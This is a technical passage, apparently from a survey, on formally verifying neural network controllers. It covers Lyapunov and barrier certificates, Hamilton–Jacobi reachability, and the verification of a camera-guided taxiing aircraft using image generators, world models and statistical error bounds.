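If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, the right-hand side is at most ρ for any state with V(x) ≤ ρ, so V stays at or below ρ. For x′ = 0.5x + w and V = x², the inequality holds with κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 2w². With ρ = 1, the condition ψ(w) ≤ κρ becomes |w| ≤ 0.5. This bound is tight, because a larger disturbance could move the state from 1 to beyond 1.

### Trouble at the equilibrium

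Suppose g(x) = 0.5x, V(x) = x² and κ = 0.25, and the whole interval from −1 to 1 has to pass the test. The next state always stays in the interval, so only the decrease condition matters:

0.75x² − 0.25x² ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is 0.5x², so the condition is true. But the verifier computes the two terms separately and encloses each between straight lines. If it bounds the first term from below with a tangent at the midpoint and the second from above with a secant, it gets the following bounds for positive x.

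| Range of x | True minimum | Computed lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.188 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | −0.047 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | −0.012 |

Each split settles the outer half and leaves the inner half undecided. A better tangent brings the bound closer to zero, but the bound stays negative on every range that starts at zero, so the splitting never ends.

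One fix is to add a small tolerance to the condition. Li and colleagues use 10⁻⁶ in their sample code. With that value, the condition here becomes V(g(x)) < 0.75V(x) + 10⁻⁶, and the verifier succeeds after nine halvings. The guarantee is slightly weaker, because V may settle at any value up to 10⁻⁶/0.25, which means |x| ends up no larger than about 0.002. This argument requires κ to be positive, because if κ were 0, V could rise by almost 10⁻⁶ at every step without failing the test.

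The other common fix is to leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. If the neighbourhood is a level set, V ≤ c₁, the proof still shows that every trajectory enters it and stays there, but not that the state converges to the equilibrium.

### Training the controller and its certificate together

Yang and colleagues trained the controller and V at the same time. They built V so that it is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere whatever its weights, which leaves only the decrease and box conditions to check. Training alternates between searching for states that violate these conditions and adjusting the weights to fix the violations. Yang and colleagues searched with fast gradient attacks instead of the slow exact solvers used in earlier methods, and ran the verifier only after training.

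Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The older test could not verify the planar quadrotor because attacks kept finding violations somewhere in the box. The hardest system was a quadrotor that senses its surroundings through a lidar and estimates its own state with a second network. Its analysis covered four state variables and four estimation errors and took 8.9 hours. This was the first formal stability proof for a quadrotor whose neural controller has to estimate the state. The controllers had only eight neurons in each hidden layer.

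The same paper shows how a small coding error can undermine a certificate. An earlier tool had reported a proof for a six-variable aircraft model. The proof was supposed to exclude only states near the equilibrium, where every variable is below 0.1 in size, but the tool's code excluded every state in which *any* variable is below 0.1 in size. If the box runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, the code excluded 47 percent of its volume instead of a millionth. After the developers corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not get the tool's training to succeed on this model.

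*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the individual counterexamples with certified training. Its method, CT-BaB, divides the box into smaller boxes, bounds the worst violation in each and trains the networks to reduce those bounds. It splits the boxes that still fail, so the training set grows where the proof is hardest. The verifier then starts from these smaller boxes instead of the original one.

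| System | Variables | Yang and colleagues: time | Yang and colleagues: certified volume | CT-BaB: time | CT-BaB: certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 25 s | 187 | 2.2 s | 458 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last region has 164 times the volume it had before, but in eight dimensions it is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. It still fills about a tenth of a percent of the box. The verifier had to examine 2.7 billion subproblems, and when it did not start from the training boxes, it failed to finish in 12 hours.

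The times also exclude training, which took 1.5 to 2 hours on the two quadrotors with CT-BaB and about eight minutes without it. With training included, CT-BaB raised the total time for the planar quadrotor from 1.2 hours to 1.5, but cut it from 9 hours to 2.8 for the quadrotor with lidar. On a pendulum with a larger torque limit, CT-BaB also shortened training, and the total fell from 8.9 minutes to 1.7.

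### Larger regions in continuous time

All these certificates apply to discrete-time plants. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers for continuous motion. Their method draws on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which describes a function W that rises from 0 at the equilibrium to 1 at the exact edge of the region of attraction. It satisfies

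∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive away from the equilibrium. Take ẋ = −x + x³, which brings every state between −1 and 1 to zero and sends larger ones off to infinity. The function W = x² changes at the rate −2x²(1 − x²), so it satisfies the equation with Ψ = 2x² and reaches 1 exactly at the edge.

A network that approximates W estimates how far the region extends, which a general Lyapunov function does not. The first training stage samples states on both sides of the estimated edge and enlarges the training box to include the states that successful trajectories visit. The second stage searches for counterexamples and corrects them.

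To check the result, Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to bound the derivatives of a network. They also required that the motion not point outward where the level set meets a side of the box, because a continuous trajectory could otherwise escape there.

The next table compares verification times with those of dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers. A dash means dReal gave no result.

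| System | Variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor, partial proof | 6 | – | 209,504 s |

On the two-variable systems, α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times as fast. But its time rose from four seconds with two variables to 21 hours with four. The quadrotor took 58 hours, and the proof covers only a thin shell where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. It shows that no trajectory starting inside the shell gets out, but not that the drone reaches its hovering position. The main difficulty is that the condition multiplies V's derivatives by the plant's equations, and linear bounds on products are loose.

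The paper's largest gains in region size are therefore unproven. It reports a region for the planar quadrotor about 150,000 times as large as the one Shi and colleagues certified, but the only evidence that trajectories starting there converge is that attacks and simulations found no failure. For a twelve-variable quadrotor, attacks did find violations of the decrease condition, although more than a million simulated trajectories all converged.

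The certified region for the cart and pole is 330 times as large as before. It has a volume of 306, but the box that Shi and colleagues used for this system has a volume of only 16. No method confined to that box could have matched the new result, so the expanding box probably explains much of the gain. The plants also differ, because the earlier one moves in discrete steps.

### Certificates at VNN-COMP

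Two VNN-COMP benchmarks test whether tools can check certificates. One of them, Cersyve, has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Kaulen and colleagues explain that each file combines the plant, the constraints, the controller and the certificate in one network. The tool has to prove, over the whole bounded state space, that every state the certificate marks as safe satisfies the constraints and that the system never leaves the marked set.

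LSNC-ReLU tests the Lyapunov condition for a planar quadrotor. According to Ladner and colleagues, the controller and the Lyapunov function V were trained with CT-BaB, and each specification covers a random ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The designers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that tools without support for sines and cosines could handle the problem. A proof therefore applies to this network, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two, as in the neural abstractions described earlier.

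### The states from which safety can be kept

The certificates in cersyve come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which finds the states from which *some* control can keep the system safe under any disturbance. A forward reachable set instead contains the states the system can reach under a given controller.

It begins with a function l(x) that is zero or negative exactly at the failure states, such as the distance to an obstacle. The value v(x, t) is the smallest l that occurs between time t and the horizon T if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. If v is positive, the controller can avoid failure. If v is zero or negative, it cannot guarantee this, and the set of these states is the backward reachable tube. The value function solves

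min{∂v/∂t + H, l − v} = 0, with v(x, T) = l(x),

where H is the largest value of ∇v·f(x, u, d) that the control u can secure against the worst disturbance d. A solver starts at the horizon and works backward in time.

Consider a car that approaches a wall at speed s from a distance D and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs s²/10 metres to stop, so over a long enough horizon the value is

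v = D − s²/10.

At 20 metres per second, the car is safe from any distance above 40 metres. The value also gives the margin, which is 10 metres if the car is 50 metres away.

Standard solvers store v on a grid, which soon becomes too large as variables are added, so researchers train networks to approximate v instead. A learned value function does not guarantee safety by itself, because a small error can mark a state as safe when failure is unavoidable. Suppose a network learns D − s²/12 for the car. It marks 35 metres as safe at 20 metres per second, although the car needs 40 metres to stop. All the states it marks as safe lie in front of the wall, so the constraint check passes. But even under full braking, the learned value falls at a rate of s/6, so the car can leave the marked set, and the second check fails.

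If the network learns D − s²/8, the value rises under full braking and both checks pass. The marked set is smaller than it could be, because it requires 50 metres when 40 would be enough, but the car can stay in it indefinitely. A learned value function that passes both checks therefore guarantees safety as well as a barrier function does, even if it is far from the true value.

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) introduces the cersyve tasks and reports learned value functions that passed such checks on all nine. Its verifier uses mixed-integer programming. In the robot dog task, a network fitted to the controlled robot's behaviour models the system, so the proof for that task also depends on how closely the network matches the robot.

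### When the controller misjudges its state

Standard Hamilton–Jacobi analysis assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, drop this assumption but fix the controller in advance. The controller π then receives x + e instead of x, where e is an estimation error within known bounds. Since the controller no longer has a choice, the only free inputs are the disturbance and the error, and the analysis treats both as adversaries:

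H = the minimum over d and e of ∇v·f(x, π(x + e), d).

If the controller is simple, the analysis can compute the minimum exactly. If the controller is a neural network, a network verifier bounds its outputs over all the estimates possible at x, and the analysis uses the worst control within those bounds. The result is sound but can be loose. For example, if the network outputs steering and throttle, the bounds may allow the sharpest turn together with full throttle, even if the network never chooses both.

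The resulting values can also guide controller design. If the car brakes fully once its estimated distance falls to s²/10, overestimating the distance by 2 metres makes it hit the wall. Braking 2 metres earlier prevents the collision. Lin and colleagues propose computing the value function for several controller settings, such as the braking distance here, and choosing the one with the best safety margin. They tested their method on an aircraft taxiing along a runway and a rover steered by a neural network.

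They also argue that barrier functions designed for uncertain measurements may not exist if the error bound is too large. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis computes the safe set directly, so nobody has to guess a suitable function first. But it covers only a finite time horizon, and solving it on a grid is practical only for systems with few variables. A strict proof must also account for the solver's error between grid points.

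### Timed goals and missing certificates

Formal specifications distinguish requirements that must always hold from those with a deadline. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, in which "always" and "eventually" can each apply to a time interval. A barrier function suits a requirement with no end time, such as "always stay above the ground". Reachable sets show where the system can be at each moment, so they suit requirements like "reach the goal between 5 and 6 seconds from now".

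A Lyapunov function gives some information about time, but the estimate can be poor. In the example with g(x) = 0.5x, suppose the verifier has proved the decrease with κ = 0.1. The guarantee is then V(xₜ) ≤ 0.9ᵗV(x₀), which shows that a state starting at x = 1 is within 0.1 of zero after 44 steps, although it actually gets there in four. A Lyapunov function is even less suited to the navigation robot's task in the previous case, since the robot must be in the goal region at six seconds and need not stay there.

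Reachability analysis needs only the system and a starting set, while a certificate has to be found before it can be checked. We learn little about the system when a candidate fails. Consider a loop that maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0). Every state reaches zero within two steps, and exact reachable sets would show this at once. But V = x₁² + x₂² fails the test because it rises from 1 to 4 when the state moves from (0, 1) to (2, 0). The function V = x₁² + 8x₂² passes because it at least halves at every step.

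A certificate must also hold throughout its region, while a reachable set only has to cover the states that trajectories from the starting set visit. This helps explain why CORA could prove a five-second property of a twelve-variable quadrotor in half a minute, while the largest system with a complete Lyapunov proof here has eight variables. The comparison is rough because the controllers and tasks differ.

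The two methods can also work together. If forward analysis shows that every trajectory from a large starting set enters a certified region by step 50, the Lyapunov function covers all later steps. Both analyses must use the same model of the loop, because a certificate for a discrete-time plant does not apply to continuous motion.

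## The taxiing aircraft: when the controller sees through a camera

In most of the closed loops described so far, the controller receives the state itself or a measurement that can be computed from it with an equation. A camera supplies an image instead, and no equation gives the image for a given state. Researchers have studied this problem on a small aircraft that steers itself along a runway. Most of them replace the camera with a model and verify the resulting loop, so the value of each proof depends on how well the model matches the camera.

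### Steering by 128 pixels

A Cessna 208B taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Its state has two variables: the distance p from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. Once per second, a network estimates both from an image, and a simple rule turns the estimates p̂ and θ̂ into a steering angle:

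φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, with the angles in degrees.

Between these updates the state advances in steps of Δt = 0.05 seconds:

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ and θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed, L is the 5 metres between the front and rear wheels, and the change in θ is in radians. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, where the runway ends. It should also move to the middle of the runway and remain there.

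The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane. The controller crops each one and shrinks it to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers. For an image classifier, the input set is usually a box around one photograph. For the taxiing aircraft, the set would have to contain every image the camera could take from a given state, with all possible lighting and skid marks. Nobody knows how to write that set down.

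### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz (not the Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) to produce the images. One network, the generator, produces an image for a given state, while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. Besides p and θ, the generator takes two latent variables, which are numbers with no fixed meaning that account for differences between images at the same state.

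The training data were 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Because verifiers at the time worked best on plain ReLU networks, Katz and colleagues then trained a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to imitate the generator. Connecting it to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128. The analysis has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
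2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values from −0.8 to 0.8, using DeepZ's zonotopes and splitting.
3. Put the ranges of p, θ and φ into the equations of motion to get a box of next states, and link the cell to every cell the box touches.
4. Follow the links forward from the starting cells, or backward from the cells off the runway.

The forward reachable sets, starting from any position on the runway and any heading error up to 10 degrees, shrank for 16 seconds and then stopped changing. The aircraft therefore stays in that final region indefinitely, and the proof needs no Lyapunov function. The backward search proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most cells. It did not prove this for cells near the edges with the aircraft pointing outward, where it probably has no time to turn.

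These results hold for every image the generator can produce. They extend to the simulator's camera only if the generator covers every image that camera can take, and to a real camera only if the simulator is also accurate. To measure this coverage, Katz and colleagues used a network verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. The matches were close but not exact, so the proof does not strictly cover even the training images.

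If every real image lay within a known distance r of a generated one, a verifier could close this gap by also checking every image within r of the generated ones. But measuring r on a sample doesn't bound the distance for images outside the sample.

### Smaller sets for the same generator

Dependency loss makes the box in step 3 too large, because the box combines the largest θ with the largest φ even though the controller steers against the heading error. Each cell is 0.17 metres by 0.47 degrees. If the network's estimates were perfect, the heading after one second would be about 0.56θ − 0.74p, which varies by 0.39 degrees over a cell. Adding the separate ranges of θ and φ gives 0.80 degrees, about twice as much. Rounding the box out to whole cells adds a second error at every step.

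Cai and colleagues reduced both errors. To reduce the first, they used nnenum to pass exact star sets through the generator and controller, then applied a linear approximation of the plant, with a bound on its error, to the same stars. Using the same stars preserves the link between θ and φ. To reduce the second, they unrolled two control periods at a time and rounded to cells only at the end of each pair.

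| Method | Cells reached from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final region | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Composed, one step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Composed, two steps | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The final region shrank by 64 percent, but the second step multiplied the computing time by 77. When the problem was made harder with cells twice as long and wide, only the two-step method was precise enough to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. The proofs still concern the same image generator, so smaller sets don't make them apply any better to the real camera.

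Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. The state is the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle, divided into a 100 × 100 grid, and the controller reads a 32 × 32 pixel image 20 times per second. Analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, even for a nearly stationary car 60 metres away. A car moving at less than 0.3 metres per second covers at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but once the computed set of reachable states touches the next cell, the analysis includes that whole cell, which is 60 centimetres long. The computed set can therefore approach the obstacle at 12 metres per second. Analysing three steps together proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, and the other 3,868 remained undecided.

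### Steering without a control period

Rounding at every control period also means that a faster controller is harder to verify. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, avoided this on the taxiing aircraft by assuming continuous feedback, as immrax does for the pendulum. In each cell, they replaced the generator and controller with a linear model,

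φ = a₁p + a₂θ + b + e, where e lies in a fixed interval.

They simulated trajectories to estimate the region the aircraft crosses during one analysis step, enlarged it, and fitted the linear model there. They set the interval for e from the largest differences between the model and the network. CORA then computed the reachable set. If that set extended beyond the region, they enlarged the region and fitted the model again.

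| Control frequency | Cells from which the aircraft stays on the runway |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, wider intervals for e | 83% |

The continuous results are proved only if e covers the network's deviation in every cell. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to check this with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but for about 80 percent of the cells the tools ran out of time or crashed, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours. Most of the remaining checks succeeded, and a few failed by around 5 percent, so they widened the intervals by 10 percent. The 83 percent figure is therefore not fully proved even for the generator, and it depends on the same assumption about the camera as the earlier work.

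### A latent variable for the sun

The latent variables of a cGAN have no physical meaning, so a proof for all values from −0.8 to 0.8 does not tell an engineer which conditions it covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace them with measurable quantities. A world model is a network that predicts what a system will observe. Theirs builds a coarse picture h from the state, enlarges it in stages, and lets the latent variables z adjust its appearance by

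(1 + γ(z))h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear in z. For colour images of the braking problem, z is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. Standard verifiers can bound every operation in the model, including the product of γ(z) and h. The colour model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds.

On the taxiing images, a world model had a typical pixel error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for Katz and colleagues' generator, which was about the same size. This is a fair sign of progress, since the older generator did worse despite indirect exposure to the test images during training. The comparison on colour braking images is weaker because the world model received the true height of the sun for each test image, while the cGAN's latent variables stayed at their central values.

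Akinwande and colleagues did not verify the taxiing aircraft with the new model. They tested their verification method on the braking problem, both with Cai and colleagues' grey-image generator and with the colour world model. The method extends the open-loop verifier α,β-CROWN to a loop of up to 238 steps:

1. Simulate 5,000 samples from each cell. If one collides, mark the cell as falsified.
2. Bound the remaining cells forward one step at a time, and split those still undecided, as CLIPPER does.
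3. Unroll several steps and bound them together.
4. Combine the forward sets with a backward analysis from the collision states, as FABRIC does.

| Images | Method | GPU-hours | Verified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, cGAN | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, cGAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

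Most of the falsified cells provide little information about the controller, because even full braking cannot stop the car in time from about 32 percent of the state space. All but three of the undecided colour cells were still to be analysed.

Backward analysis contributed the most, with 3,774 of the grey proofs and 4,216 of the colour ones. Unrolling settled three grey cells and no colour cells. Akinwande and colleagues have not found out why. One possible reason is that their forward analysis does not round its sets out to the grid at every step. For Cai and colleagues, unrolling had reduced the error caused by that rounding.

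The colour result also depends on a change to the controller. The original version estimates distance with an attention network, the kind used in transformers. Akinwande and colleagues replaced this with a smaller convolutional network. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, their method verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate as the convolutional network's.

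The guarantee covers every starting state in a verified cell and every height of the sun, even if that height changes from one image to the next. It is not probabilistic. It does not cover rain or other roads, and no theorem relates the world model to the simulated camera or to a real one. The computation also does not fully account for rounding errors.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), by contrast, remove latent variables because they widen the set of images a verifier has to consider. Their model produces one image per state, and its training penalises differences between the controller's responses to generated and real images. In a mountain-car task, this penalty reduced the average gap between trajectories simulated with the model and those simulated with real images from 3.05 to 0.07 percent of the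 state range.

Across four tasks, the verifier's bounds on how well the system met its specification were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN. Part of that gain comes from proving less, since the proof covers only one image per state and so does not cover the same scene under different light.

### When the generator misses an image

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, object that an analysis of this kind is only as accurate as its model of the images. They took full-size colour images directly from X-Plane, rather than from the generator, at about a million grid points. They then used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to find the states from which the aircraft leaves the runway. Their state includes the aircraft's position along the runway, which the two-variable model represents only through the latent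 variables.

The unsafe set changed considerably with that position. It was also larger than it would be with perfect estimates, especially near the edges, where the camera on an aircraft pointing outward captures little of the runway. These failures do not contradict the proof by Katz and colleagues, because the controller they verified reads different images. But the failures show that a generator has to reproduce an effect that its state variables omit. The grid method proves nothing about states between the grid points.

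*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) repeated the analysis for different times of day and weather. The controller did better at night than in the morning, and well-lit runway markings were one cause of failure. The proof by Katz and colleagues does not cover other weather or times of day, which they left to future work.

### Bounds on what the network gets wrong

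One reply to the objection is to bound the network's error instead of modelling images. The controller uses only p̂ and θ̂. If p̂ is always within 0.5 metres of p and θ̂ within 1 degree of θ, the steering angle is off by at most 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 1 = 0.81 degrees. The Hamilton–Jacobi analysis by Lin and colleagues assumes a bound of this kind. Recorded images can't establish that such a bound always holds, because the error could be larger on other images. Two groups therefore use bounds that hold only with some probability.

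In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for the taxiing task. They divided positions and headings into a few classes and counted how often the network confused them on 11,108 images. For one heading class, the network was correct 67.5 percent of the time. They put these frequencies into a model that moves between states at random and used a standard tool to compute the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. They also computed confidence intervals because the frequencies are estimates.

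The result applies to the real camera if the images are representative and conditions do not change. The model also draws a new error at each step, based only on the current state. If the network errs 10 percent of the time, three errors in a row have a probability of 0.1 percent in the model. But if the errors come from glare that lasts for several images, the true probability could be close to 10 percent.

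*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating each whole trajectory as one sample. The method, called conformal prediction, records the largest error on each of N trajectories and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a confidence of 1 − α, the bound is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 trajectories and α = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest. If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its largest error stays within the bound with a probability of at least 95 percent.

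A tool such as Verisig can then compute reachable sets as if the bound always held, and the true trajectory stays inside them with at least the same probability. Because errors are larger in some states than in others, Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions with separate bounds and split α among them. On a mountain car with a camera and a small racing car with a laser scanner, this approach gave smaller reachable sets than an earlier method whose bounds vary with time.

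*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) calls such guarantees marginal, meaning they hold on average over all trajectories. A 95 percent guarantee would allow an aircraft to leave the computed sets every time it started from some rare position, as long as those starts made up no more than 5 percent of the total.

High confidence also takes a lot of data. The method gives a finite bound only if N + 1 is at least 1/α, so a failure probability of one in a million requires 999,999 recorded trajectories. At 16 seconds each, that is about 185 days of continuous taxiing. If the aircraft moves to an airport with different markings, the recorded errors may no longer be representative, and the stated probability no longer applies.
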